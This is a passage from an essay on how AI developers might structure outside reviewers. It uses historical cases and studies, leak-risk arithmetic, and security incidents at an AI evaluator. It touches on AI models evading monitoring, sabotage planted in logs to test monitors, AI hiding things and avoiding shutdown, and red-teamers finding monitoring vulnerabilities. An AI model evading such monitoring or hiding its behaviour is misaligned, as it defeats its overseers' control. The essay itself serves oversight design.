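About two weeks before the attack, the general in charge of southern Israel asked military intelligence to re-examine its view of Hamas. Military intelligence gave the job to the head of the Palestinian section in its research division rather than to the review unit, so the analysts were in effect checking their own work. The section head saw no reason to change the assessment.

Israel also had rival teams. In 1973 one organisation made the national assessment, and the inquiry wanted others to offer their own. By 2023 at least five bodies had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, and all failed. Kuperwasser blames their similar information and methods, and says only one concentrated on threats along the border. If the five bodies' errors correlated at 0.8, they were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent bodies.

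Israel also did not run a red-team exercise of the kind that might have helped. It had obtained Hamas's attack plan in 2022, but officers dismissed it as aspirational. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have run a war game to see whether the plan would work. The analysts would then have had to defend or abandon their belief that Hamas lacked the ability to carry it out, instead of arguing about its intentions.

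The mistaken view also came from political leaders. Jones and Pinfold (2025) argue in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that dissenting assessments never carried enough weight to overcome priorities set by the Prime Minister's Office. Seniority would not necessarily have helped a critic. Roll (2025) points out in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that in 1973 the government ignored a correct warning from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency.

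One terrible failure does not prove that the unit was useless for fifty years, since surprises it helped to prevent would attract little attention. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book about the unit, says the book judged it by whether it made analysts compete and examine their assumptions, not by how often it was right. The book also found that the unit worked best when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. The critics therefore depended on the organisation they were supposed to challenge. If they were too confrontational, they damaged their relations with the analysts and might miss discussions they needed to know about.

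### Outside advocates in the surveillance court

Another remedy comes from the US surveillance court, where judges had for years heard only from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advocates eligible for security clearance. When an application raises a new or significant legal question, the court must appoint an advocate unless it finds this inappropriate. It may also appoint one in other cases.

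The court rarely appoints these advocates. It received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*, while advocates have typically appeared in only a handful of matters a year. Most applications are requests to watch a particular target under settled law, so the small number of appointments is not necessarily a bad sign. The Administrative Office must publish the number of appointments, the advocates' names and how often the court decided against appointing one, so outsiders can at least see how often the court uses them.

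The advocates have changed some results. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former prosecutor, objected to the FBI's rules for searching foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. Judge Thomas Hogan upheld the rules but ordered the FBI to report certain searches to the court. In 2018 other advocates helped persuade Judge James Boasberg that the FBI's rules were inadequate. An appeals court upheld part of his decision the following year, and the FBI began requiring staff to write down a reason before reading the results of such searches. The judges might have reached the same conclusions without the advocates, but they had not heard such arguments from the government.

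Advocates are less likely to help when the law is clear but the facts presented to the court are wrong. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, without appointing an advocate. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. An advocate who had seen only the applications would probably have missed many of them, because finding an omission usually requires the underlying files. An outside critic who reads only an AI developer's risk report would have the same problem.

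### The Covid-19 Inquiry's red teams

Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry proposed bringing in critics before a crisis. In its first report, published in July 2024, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options and had not challenged the advice enough. She also found that advisers lacked the freedom to develop different views and that groupthink weakened their advice. The country had planned mainly for a flu pandemic, so a useful critic would have had to question the choice of disease as well as check the plans.

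Hallett recommended that the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use red teams to challenge their evidence, policies and advice on major emergencies. She wanted the teams to come from outside government and the civil service. Outsiders would counter officials' tendency to think alike better than an official asked to play devil's advocate.

In its January 2025 response, the UK government supported the use of red teams. This will achieve little unless ministers also decide what the teams may read, who sets their questions and who has to answer them. The Inquiry had good evidence that too few people challenged the plans, but it could not test whether a red team would have changed them. Governments could also ignore a red team's report, just as the Inquiry found they had failed to act on lessons from earlier pandemic exercises.

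### Opponents who agree on a test

An adversarial collaboration gives critics more power, because the other side must say in advance what would count against it. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published one in *Nature* that tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a physical system's parts form a unified whole, and its supporters expect the most important activity towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this broadcast.

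Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and approved the predictions. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected the data. In the experiments, 256 people viewed faces, objects, letters and meaningless shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while the researchers recorded their brain activity with three methods.

| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Researchers found |
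|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | In both, but with some details missing from the prefrontal cortex |
| How does the activity change over time? | It lasts as long as the image | It surges when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some areas at the back tracked how long the image lasted; there was generally no surge at the end |
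| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and back, briefly | Some synchrony between front and back, but none that lasted at the back |

The experiment showed that at least one important prediction of each theory had failed, but it left open which theory was better and whether either was wrong. Supporters of each theory gave reasons why the failures did not refute it. In 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and objecting that the experiment had not tested the theory's core ideas.

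An AI developer and its reviewers could run a similar test on a narrower question. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model could evade monitoring for a month, and a reviewer thinks the chance is 30%. They could agree to hide 200 attempts at sabotage in the model's logs and count how many the monitoring misses. Before the test, each would write down what their new estimate would be if it missed none, five or twenty. The consciousness researchers' experience suggests that writing these estimates down beforehand matters, because people can agree on a prediction and still disagree about what its failure means.

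### What critics need

The most useful critics in these cases had some combination of access, freedom to choose their questions, a right to an answer, and independence from the people they criticised. It is reasonable to infer from these few cases that such a combination helps, but no experiment has tested it.

Equal access matters most for judging risk. Matt Blaze had much less access to the Clipper chip than the official panel, but he could demonstrate the flaw he found. A critic who disputes a risk estimate can't demonstrate that it is wrong, so the developer can always reply that the critic would change their mind after seeing the redacted evidence. The METR team at Anthropic has nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, which makes this reply harder to use.

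Critics should also choose what to examine. The surveillance court's advocates get involved only when a judge asks them, and Britain's scientific advisers mostly answered questions the government set. Transluce must ask OpenAI each time it wants more access. A developer could let each review team spend, say, a fifth of its time on any question it chooses, within the agreed security rules. This would also give an authentic dissenter time to find evidence for a vague worry.

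Israel's generals could ignore their critics partly because they did not have to explain why they disagreed. A developer should answer its critics in writing, stating which claims it accepts, which it rejects and what evidence would change its mind. The answer need not be long. If it contains secrets, the developer could give the full version to the other reviewers and the board and publish a shorter one. The developer should answer only the main criticisms, since replying to every minor one could take so much time that the important ones are neglected.

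Finally, the people being criticized should not decide whether to reappoint their critic, because a critic who wants to stay would then have a good reason to argue only hard enough to look useful. A judge, not the government's lawyers, chooses the surveillance court's advocates, whereas the influence of Israel's review unit depended on the head of military intelligence. A developer that appoints its own critics could let its board or an outside body decide whether to keep them.

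## Does ideological variety improve review?

A panel that wants sincere critics could look for people whose political or moral outlook differs from its other members'. Outlook matters little when reviewers attack a monitoring system, but more when they must decide what ambiguous evidence means, which harms to look for and how much risk is acceptable.

### How shared values hide assumptions

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question cannot judge how strong their case is. He also thought they should hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them. Charlan Nemeth's later experiments on devil's advocates are consistent with this view.

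In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions, and that people rarely notice an assumption everyone around them shares. One of her examples is early humans' chipped stones. Anthropologists who believed that men's hunting had driven human evolution saw the stones as hunting tools. Others later pointed out that women could have used the same stones to gather and prepare plants. The stones fitted both accounts, so measuring them more carefully would not have exposed the assumption.

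Something similar could happen in AI review. Reviewers who entered the field because they fear a catastrophe may look for one dramatic act of sabotage, while a reviewer who has studied how welfare agencies use software might ask about thousands of small wrong decisions that no monitor would flag.

Longino thinks criticism can expose background assumptions if a community meets four conditions. One condition was equal intellectual authority, which she tempered in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) to allow for differences in expertise.

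| Longino's condition | What a confidential panel can do | What needs a public |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised places for criticism | Circulate written objections among its members | Outsiders need something to read and somewhere to reply |
| People respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds | Make the developer answer each main objection | Outsiders must see the answers to judge them |
| Shared standards that critics can appeal to | Agree beforehand what would count as adequate evidence | Outsiders can dispute the standards only if the panel publishes them |
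| Tempered equality of intellectual authority | Give all members the same evidence and an equal chance to speak | People whom the vetting excludes have no say |

A confidential panel can therefore do fairly well on responses and standards. It does worst on equality, because the vetting rules may contain the assumption that needs questioning. If the rules define expertise as experience in AI safety research, everyone on the panel may share that field's idea of what a serious harm is. Publishing the standards and reasoning would let outsiders challenge that idea, even if they never saw the secret evidence.

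### Politically mixed editors on Wikipedia

Longino gives a reason why variety might help, but not an estimate of how much. Wikipedia offers a large sample of people who disagree about politics and still have to produce a single text. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied about 233,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They gave each editor a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They measured a group's polarisation by the variance of its members' scores, and used software to rate the quality of each article on a six-step scale.

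More polarised groups of editors had better-rated articles, after adjusting for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 19 for political articles and roughly doubled them for articles on social issues and science.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit rise in variance, which is the difference between a group of identical editors and a group split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A more realistic rise of 0.1 would increase the odds by about 34% for political articles and by 6% to 8% for the others. The larger increase for political articles still suggests that political variety helps most when the subject is political.

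The editors' discussion pages suggest how disagreement helped. The most polarised third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, but their vocabulary was 23% more varied. Polarised groups also argued at greater length, were less abusive and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as its requirement of a neutral point of view. But editors who responded to a survey described bitter conflicts when one person took on a like-minded group, and these often ended in a ban. An AI panel with one sceptic and five believers might have similar conflicts without gaining the benefits of disagreement.

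These results warrant caution. Among the 28 Americans whose answers Shi and colleagues could use, stated party allegiance correlated at only 0.35 with the score inferred from edits. The software predicts how Wikipedia's editors would rate an article, not whether the article is true. Editors also choose what to work on, and those willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. Shi and colleagues accept that randomly assigned mixed groups might do no better than uniform ones.

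*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Wikipedias in Serbo-Croatian languages, also suggests that ideological variety helps. It describes political division among the Serbian edition's editors as a strength, whereas a group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition for years.

### Views on immigration and estimates of its effects

Wikipedia's editors work on a shared text, whereas AI review teams might work separately from the same evidence. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines a closer parallel, an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253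 estimates and rated one another's methods without seeing the results.

| Teams' view of immigration | Number of teams | Average estimated effect on support for welfare | Average mark for methods (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | +0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | +0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | +0.03 |

The averages differ slightly, in the expected direction. Adjusting for the teams' size, disciplines, skills and experience widened the gap between favourable and unfavourable teams from 0.033 to 0.085, which is as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the adjusted estimates. Five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, including whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by each year's net arrivals.

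Teams with strong views in either direction got lower marks than moderate teams. People with strong views may therefore bring weaker methods as well as different ones, although Borjas and Breznau point out that the markers may just have preferred conventional methods.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), who had earlier criticised the study of referees and red cards, reproduced the numbers in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* but rejected the conclusion. They objected that the coding of researchers' disciplines had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When they changed the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentary on the dispute, quotes their finding that the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of the 84 versions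 of the analysis they ran.

Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient test of significance. They replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) that the claim of a coding error was "simply false". In another version of the paper (Breznau and Borjas, 2026), they added that their critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which might be a sign of bias in the checks.

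Both sides agree that the original paper's numbers are reproducible, so the dispute is about which methods are reasonable. A result that depends so much on the treatment of four teams is too fragile to justify choosing reviewers by their politics. But the dispute shows the value of letting hostile critics rerun an analysis. An AI developer could arrange this inside a vetted pool by giving one team's data and code to another team that doubts its conclusion.

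### Team B

In 1976 the US government chose outsiders for their views and gave them access to the same secret intelligence as its own analysts. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought official estimates had underrated Soviet nuclear forces. It persuaded George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, to let outside teams examine the evidence. Two teams studied technical questions about missile accuracy and air defence. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and became known as Team B.

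The team's report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the members as "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one. They had at most twelve weeks to digest the material and write the report.

Their main criticism was that official analysts engaged in "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. Many Americans believed that the weapons were useful only for deterrence because nobody could win a nuclear war. Longino expects outsiders to notice shared assumptions like this one, which had probably caused mistakes. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the official estimate in 1964 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Analysts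 had assumed that the Soviet Union would be content with a force large enough to deter an attack.

Team B then made a large assumption of its own. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking the forces to do it. Pipes recalled heated arguments among the members, but they all came from one side of the wider debate, so the team was badly placed to question this. Garthoff compared its claims with what became known later:

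| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defences against missiles | The Soviet Union would field them | It did not |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | The Soviet Union might convert them to intercontinental range | It converted none |
| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy were not restraining it | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |
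| Detecting submarines without using sound | The lack of evidence of a Soviet system was worrying | The threat did not arise |

The claim about submarines is particularly revealing because the team became more worried when it found nothing. Garthoff judged virtually all of the team's criticisms of the official estimate to be wrong. He was not neutral, since he had helped write earlier estimates and worked on arms control negotiations, but his politics don't affect the number of bombers.

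Team B's defenders reply that its job was to argue the other side. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalled that officials had told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. He complained that critics attacked the team members' motives without asking whether Soviet leaders were seeking superiority. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and argues that some of the failings the report identified persist in American intelligence.

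The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the B Team's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He thought it reasonable to choose people who doubted estimates that had been misleading, just as it would have been reasonable in 1962 to consult people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier exaggeration of Soviet strength. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work without asking which was right.

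Wallop's test is fair, but Team B's specific forecasts do badly on it. Moynihan's argument is better. A one-sided team can be useful if someone equally able argues the other side and a neutral person weighs both. That did not happen in 1976, when the official side sent fairly junior analysts to debate a team of generals, ambassadors and professors.

The two technical teams did much better. The committee found that they and the official analysts had learned from each other, and it called the teams' contribution constructive. Giving outsiders the evidence was therefore a good idea. The problem was choosing people who shared one outlook to answer a broad question about intentions. The committee wanted future outside panels to be "broadly representative". Garthoff thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

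If an AI developer's critics all began with the same fear, they could make Team B's mistake and treat a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence that it was hiding something. AI models do sometimes hide things, so reviewers can't rule this out, but they should say in advance what result would reassure them.

### When AI sceptics met people who were worried

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity worked together in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant subjects. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events in many fields. The exercise followed a larger forecasting tournament that had revealed how far apart such groups were.

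Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Even this question was hard to define. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a system would only have to restart copies that someone had switched off or break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder.

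The two groups were closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come and whether it would amount to extinction. They also differed in basic outlook, including how much evidence someone should need before predicting an event with no precedent.

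This panel was small, and its members' views correlated with their backgrounds, so it is impossible to tell whether outlook or type of expertise mattered more. The result is still good evidence that an ideologically mixed panel may never agree. If a panel like this averaged its two groups' medians, it would report a risk of about 10%, which neither group believed. It would do better to publish both estimates and explain which assumptions account for the difference.

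### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The sceptics and the worried participants were debating the same catastrophe, but researchers in AI ethics and AI safety often focus on different harms. Many researchers in AI ethics study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems, and some think talk of extinction distracts from them. Researchers in AI safety tend to concentrate on what more capable systems might do.

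The two communities seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within a single community, compared with the 50% or so expected if the communities were the same size and people chose partners at random. Roughly 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the communities.

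These co-authorship figures don't measure what people read or believe, so we can't tell from them how many assumptions the communities share. They do show that a developer who recruits through its safety researchers' contacts will probably meet few people from AI ethics. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 all come from the safety community, and many AI evaluators have the same funders.

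An ethics researcher could add most when a review involves judgements about people. For example, a safety team might recommend that a company keep more of its users' conversations to catch misuse. An ethics researcher who studies surveillance would be more likely to ask which users the system would wrongly flag, and whether the company had counted that as a risk. The same researcher would probably add little to a search for bugs in the monitoring code.

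The few researchers who already work with both communities are obvious candidates for a panel. But if every developer invites them, they will become another small group that everyone depends on.

### "Fairly balanced" committees in American law

Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required the membership of committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The Act exempts committees that the CIA sets up or uses, so this requirement did not apply to Team B.

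Courts have found the rule hard to apply. In 1983 a federal appeals court allowed a committee of business executives to advise President Reagan on cutting costs. Anti-hunger groups had complained that nobody on it spoke for people who relied on food programmes, but the court thought executives suited the task of finding savings. In 1989 three judges of the same court considered a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates, and each wrote a separate opinion. One thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought it was not, and the third thought the law gave judges no usable standard.

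Court challenges have occasionally succeeded. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing was unlawfully unbalanced because all its members came from law enforcement. He ordered the commission to stop work until it complied, but later let it publish its report with a notice that the commission had broken the law. By then, the people it had left out could no longer influence its discussions.

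The law seems best at catching extreme cases. It would probably be hard to show that a panel of four AI safety organisations was unbalanced, because a court would first have to decide which of their differences mattered.

### Choosing which viewpoints to include

No panel has room for every political and moral outlook. The Act's reference to a committee's functions suggests a sensible limit, which is to include only differences that could change the panel's answer to its question. An organiser could show candidates a published risk report and ask which assumption they doubt most and what evidence would settle it. The panel gains more from a candidate who names an assumption its existing members had overlooked than from one who merely votes differently.

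Someone still has to judge the candidates' answers. In 1976, the advisory board that disliked the official estimates helped choose the members of the outside teams. An AI company is tempted the other way and may prefer mild critics. Letting outside groups nominate candidates would help, provided an independent body made the final choice. Even then, as Moynihan warned, people who dislike a panel's findings will call it biased.

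Members chosen for their views may also come to see themselves as delegates. Someone who fills "the ethics seat" could lose the trust of colleagues in the community they came from by changing their mind, and a panel of such people would negotiate instead of investigating. US agencies distinguish representatives, who speak for a group, from members appointed to give their own judgement, who must pass stricter conflict-of-interest checks. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives when they wanted independent advice, and so skipped those checks. An AI panel should appoint people to give their own judgement, with fixed terms and no duty to report back to their original community.

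Some viewpoints are very rare among qualified people. According to City Journal, fewer than one in ten of the researchers in the immigration experiment wanted stricter laws, while half wanted looser ones. A random selection of six of the 71 teams would have had a 43% chance of including none of the nine with unfavourable views of immigration. Reserving a place for one of those nine would solve this, but the organiser would have only nine teams to choose from for that place and might have to accept weaker skills.

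A developer could instead pair someone who holds a rare view with an engineer who can test their ideas. The pair would need the same evidence as the other reviewers and a right to a written answer to their objections. This fits Longino's tempered equality, since the other reviewers would have to take the objections seriously without having to give the person who holds the rare view an equal say on technical questions.

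## How much does each additional reviewer add to the risk of leaks?

Every specialist, critic or visitor whom a developer admits for the sake of diversity is one more person who could reveal its secrets, deliberately or by accident, or whose computer thieves could break into. The best security argument for a small pool uses the same formula as the argument for open access. If each of n reviewers has an independent chance p of finding a flaw, at least one finds it with chance 1 − (1 − p)^n. Likewise, if each of n people who hold a secret has a yearly chance q of leaking it or having it stolen, the chance of at least one breach in a year is:

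1 − (1 − q)^n

Each reviewer is much less likely to leak than to find an ordinary flaw, so the chance of a leak keeps climbing after the chance of finding the flaw has levelled off. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding the flaw (p) and a 0.1% chance of leaking (q). Expanding the panel from ten reviewers to five hundred raises the chance of finding the flaw from 89% to almost 100%, but raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 39%. A leak is also harder to fix than a missed flaw, because a later reviewer may still find the flaw but nobody can recall stolen weights.

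A developer might reasonably accept more risk for the unusual flaw in the earlier example, where the same expansion raised the chance of success from 10% to 99%.

### How many people already hold the secret

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak and that one person's leak does not make another's more likely. It must also count everyone with access, including the developer's own staff. With q at 0.1%, the yearly chance of a breach is:

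| Employees who already hold the material | No reviewers | Ten reviewers | 400 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 91% |
| 50 | 5% | 6% | 36% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that the risk a reviewer adds depends heavily on how many insiders have the same access. A reviewer's leak changes the outcome only in a year when nobody else would have leaked. The chance of such a year is 13.5% with 2,000 employees and 95% with 50. A developer should therefore count its own staff before it turns reviewers away on security grounds. It should also count former reviewers who remember the material, because high turnover makes the pool larger than the current number of reviewers suggests.

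The 2,000-employee case is reassuring only if the first leak does all the damage. The 400 reviewers add an average of 0.4 leaks a year in both cases, so if a second leak would do as much harm as the first, they add the same expected harm however many employees there are.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to estimate how often insiders leak secrets. He studied three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the FBI's unreliable forensic tests, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 leaks a year per million insiders. Even the highest is about a quarter of the 0.1% in the example.

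Grimes deliberately kept his estimates of the leak rate low, for instance by assuming that all 30,000 of the agency's employees knew about the surveillance. He also left out theft by outsiders, which q includes. On the other hand, he used only secrets that did get out, and the people who exposed them had a moral reason to do so. His highest rate gives lower risks, but the number of insiders still matters just as much. Adding 400 reviewers would raise the risk from 39% to 44% if 2,000 employees held the material, and from 1% to 10% if 50 did.

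The assumption that each reviewer's risk is independent is harder to defend. Reviewers from one organisation usually share servers and administrators, so a single break-in could expose everything they hold. Suppose each outside organisation has a 1% yearly chance of such a break-in, however many reviewers it sends. Ten reviewers from one organisation then add a 1% risk, while ten from ten different organisations add nearly 10%. Drawing reviewers from many organisations is good for epistemic diversity, but it adds more risk than the number of reviewers suggests. Developers can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on company machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does.

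### The unilateralist's curse

Some people leak because they believe it is right. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members want only the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the member with the highest estimate decides for everyone. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to rise further above the true value, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

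Suppose six reviewers learn how to make a model help with building a pathogen. Publishing the method would be harmful, with a true value of −1. The reviewers' errors in estimating this value are independent and follow a bell curve around zero. The table shows how the chance that at least one of them publishes depends on how widely their estimates vary.

| Standard deviation of each reviewer's error | Chance that one reviewer would publish | Chance that at least one of six would |
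|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 13% |
| 1 | 16% | 65% |
| 2 | 31% | 89% |

Variety of judgement therefore raises the risk of disclosure on its own. Independent errors make a panel's average estimate more accurate, but they also increase this risk. If all six reviewers always made the same error, they would be no more likely to publish than one reviewer alone. Vetting reviewers for honesty would not help, because everyone in the example is honest.

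Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, thought nuclear secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. They were not members of any approved group, and keeping such a group small cannot protect a secret that outsiders can work out for themselves.

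Bostrom and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that the people who could act hold a majority vote and abide by it. If at least four of the six reviewers had to agree to publish the method, the chance of publication in the middle row would fall from 65% to under 1%. Giving every reviewer a veto would be a mistake, because the most cautious person would then decide. If publication were worthwhile, with a value of +1, somebody would block it 65% of the time.

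### When disclosure is the purpose

Not every unwelcome disclosure is a leak, because outside review exists partly to tell the public things that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. In March 2026, for example, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A panel that never made such disclosures would be secure but of little use to anyone outside the company.

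Bostrom and colleagues raise a harder case. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press, but most people with clearance to read them presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. One answer is to give outsiders a say. Outsiders would matter for AI too, because a majority vote corrects for bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent, and reviewers who all need the developer's goodwill may all lean towards silence.

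*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act alone already face lawsuits, lost promotions and the disapproval of friends, and that another rule against acting alone would slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but describes well-meaning people who act alone as only a minor part of the problem there.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) takes a position between the two. He points out that institutions usually limit the curse. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to fit all three categories.

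These arguments support a strict rule for the pathogen method and a much looser one for a finding that a company's monitoring is weak. Reviewers also need somewhere to take a disagreement, such as a regulator or a board committee, so that they could raise an alarm, like the chemist, without making the final decision alone.

### Break-ins and near misses

Evaluators have had security lapses. METR (2026) reported two incidents from that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a program written largely by AI. A fault in the program switched off its login check without warning. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key that METR used to access a developer's models, and received it.

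Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal tests also use models heavily and partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so it received no bill. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool that could have given someone access to unpublished data. That data should have come only from less sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some from restricted ones.

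The attackers tried the exposed tool in passing, and METR believes they took nothing. An independent security researcher found the fault, which vetted insiders had missed, and METR paid a reward for the report. This time the fault was in the reviewers' own systems.

METR already had extensive safeguards, which it described in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, checks new employees' backgrounds and gives them mock interviews to practise deflecting questions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those evaluating it can see its answers. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses. A researcher still put a key on a personal server, but separating sensitive access from ordinary access limited the damage. Since the incidents, METR has hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

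A small pool can also concentrate secrets. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Suppose any evaluator has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If one evaluator holds all four companies' secrets, the chance of losing them all is 2%. If four evaluators each hold one company's secrets, the chance of losing at least one company's rises to 7.8%, but there is almost no chance of losing all four. The average loss is the same, so the choice depends on whether four simultaneous leaks would be much worse than four separate ones. An evaluator that holds everything is also a more attractive target.

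According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used this person's login and details from a data breach at the training company Mercor to guess where the model was. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

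Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and it had no sign that its own systems were affected. It is not clear whether the contractor did safety reviews or more routine testing. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that access for about 40 companies probably meant access for thousands of people. Developers that count approved organisations instead of people may therefore badly underestimate n.

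A firmer case comes from 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Those researchers had their own copies, so the case is a strong argument against handing out weights but a weaker one against letting people query a model on the developer's computers.

Leaks also start on the developers' side. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that the public first learned of Mythos because a security lapse left details of it in an open database. According to Hurel and colleagues, US prosecutors in 2025 charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centres.

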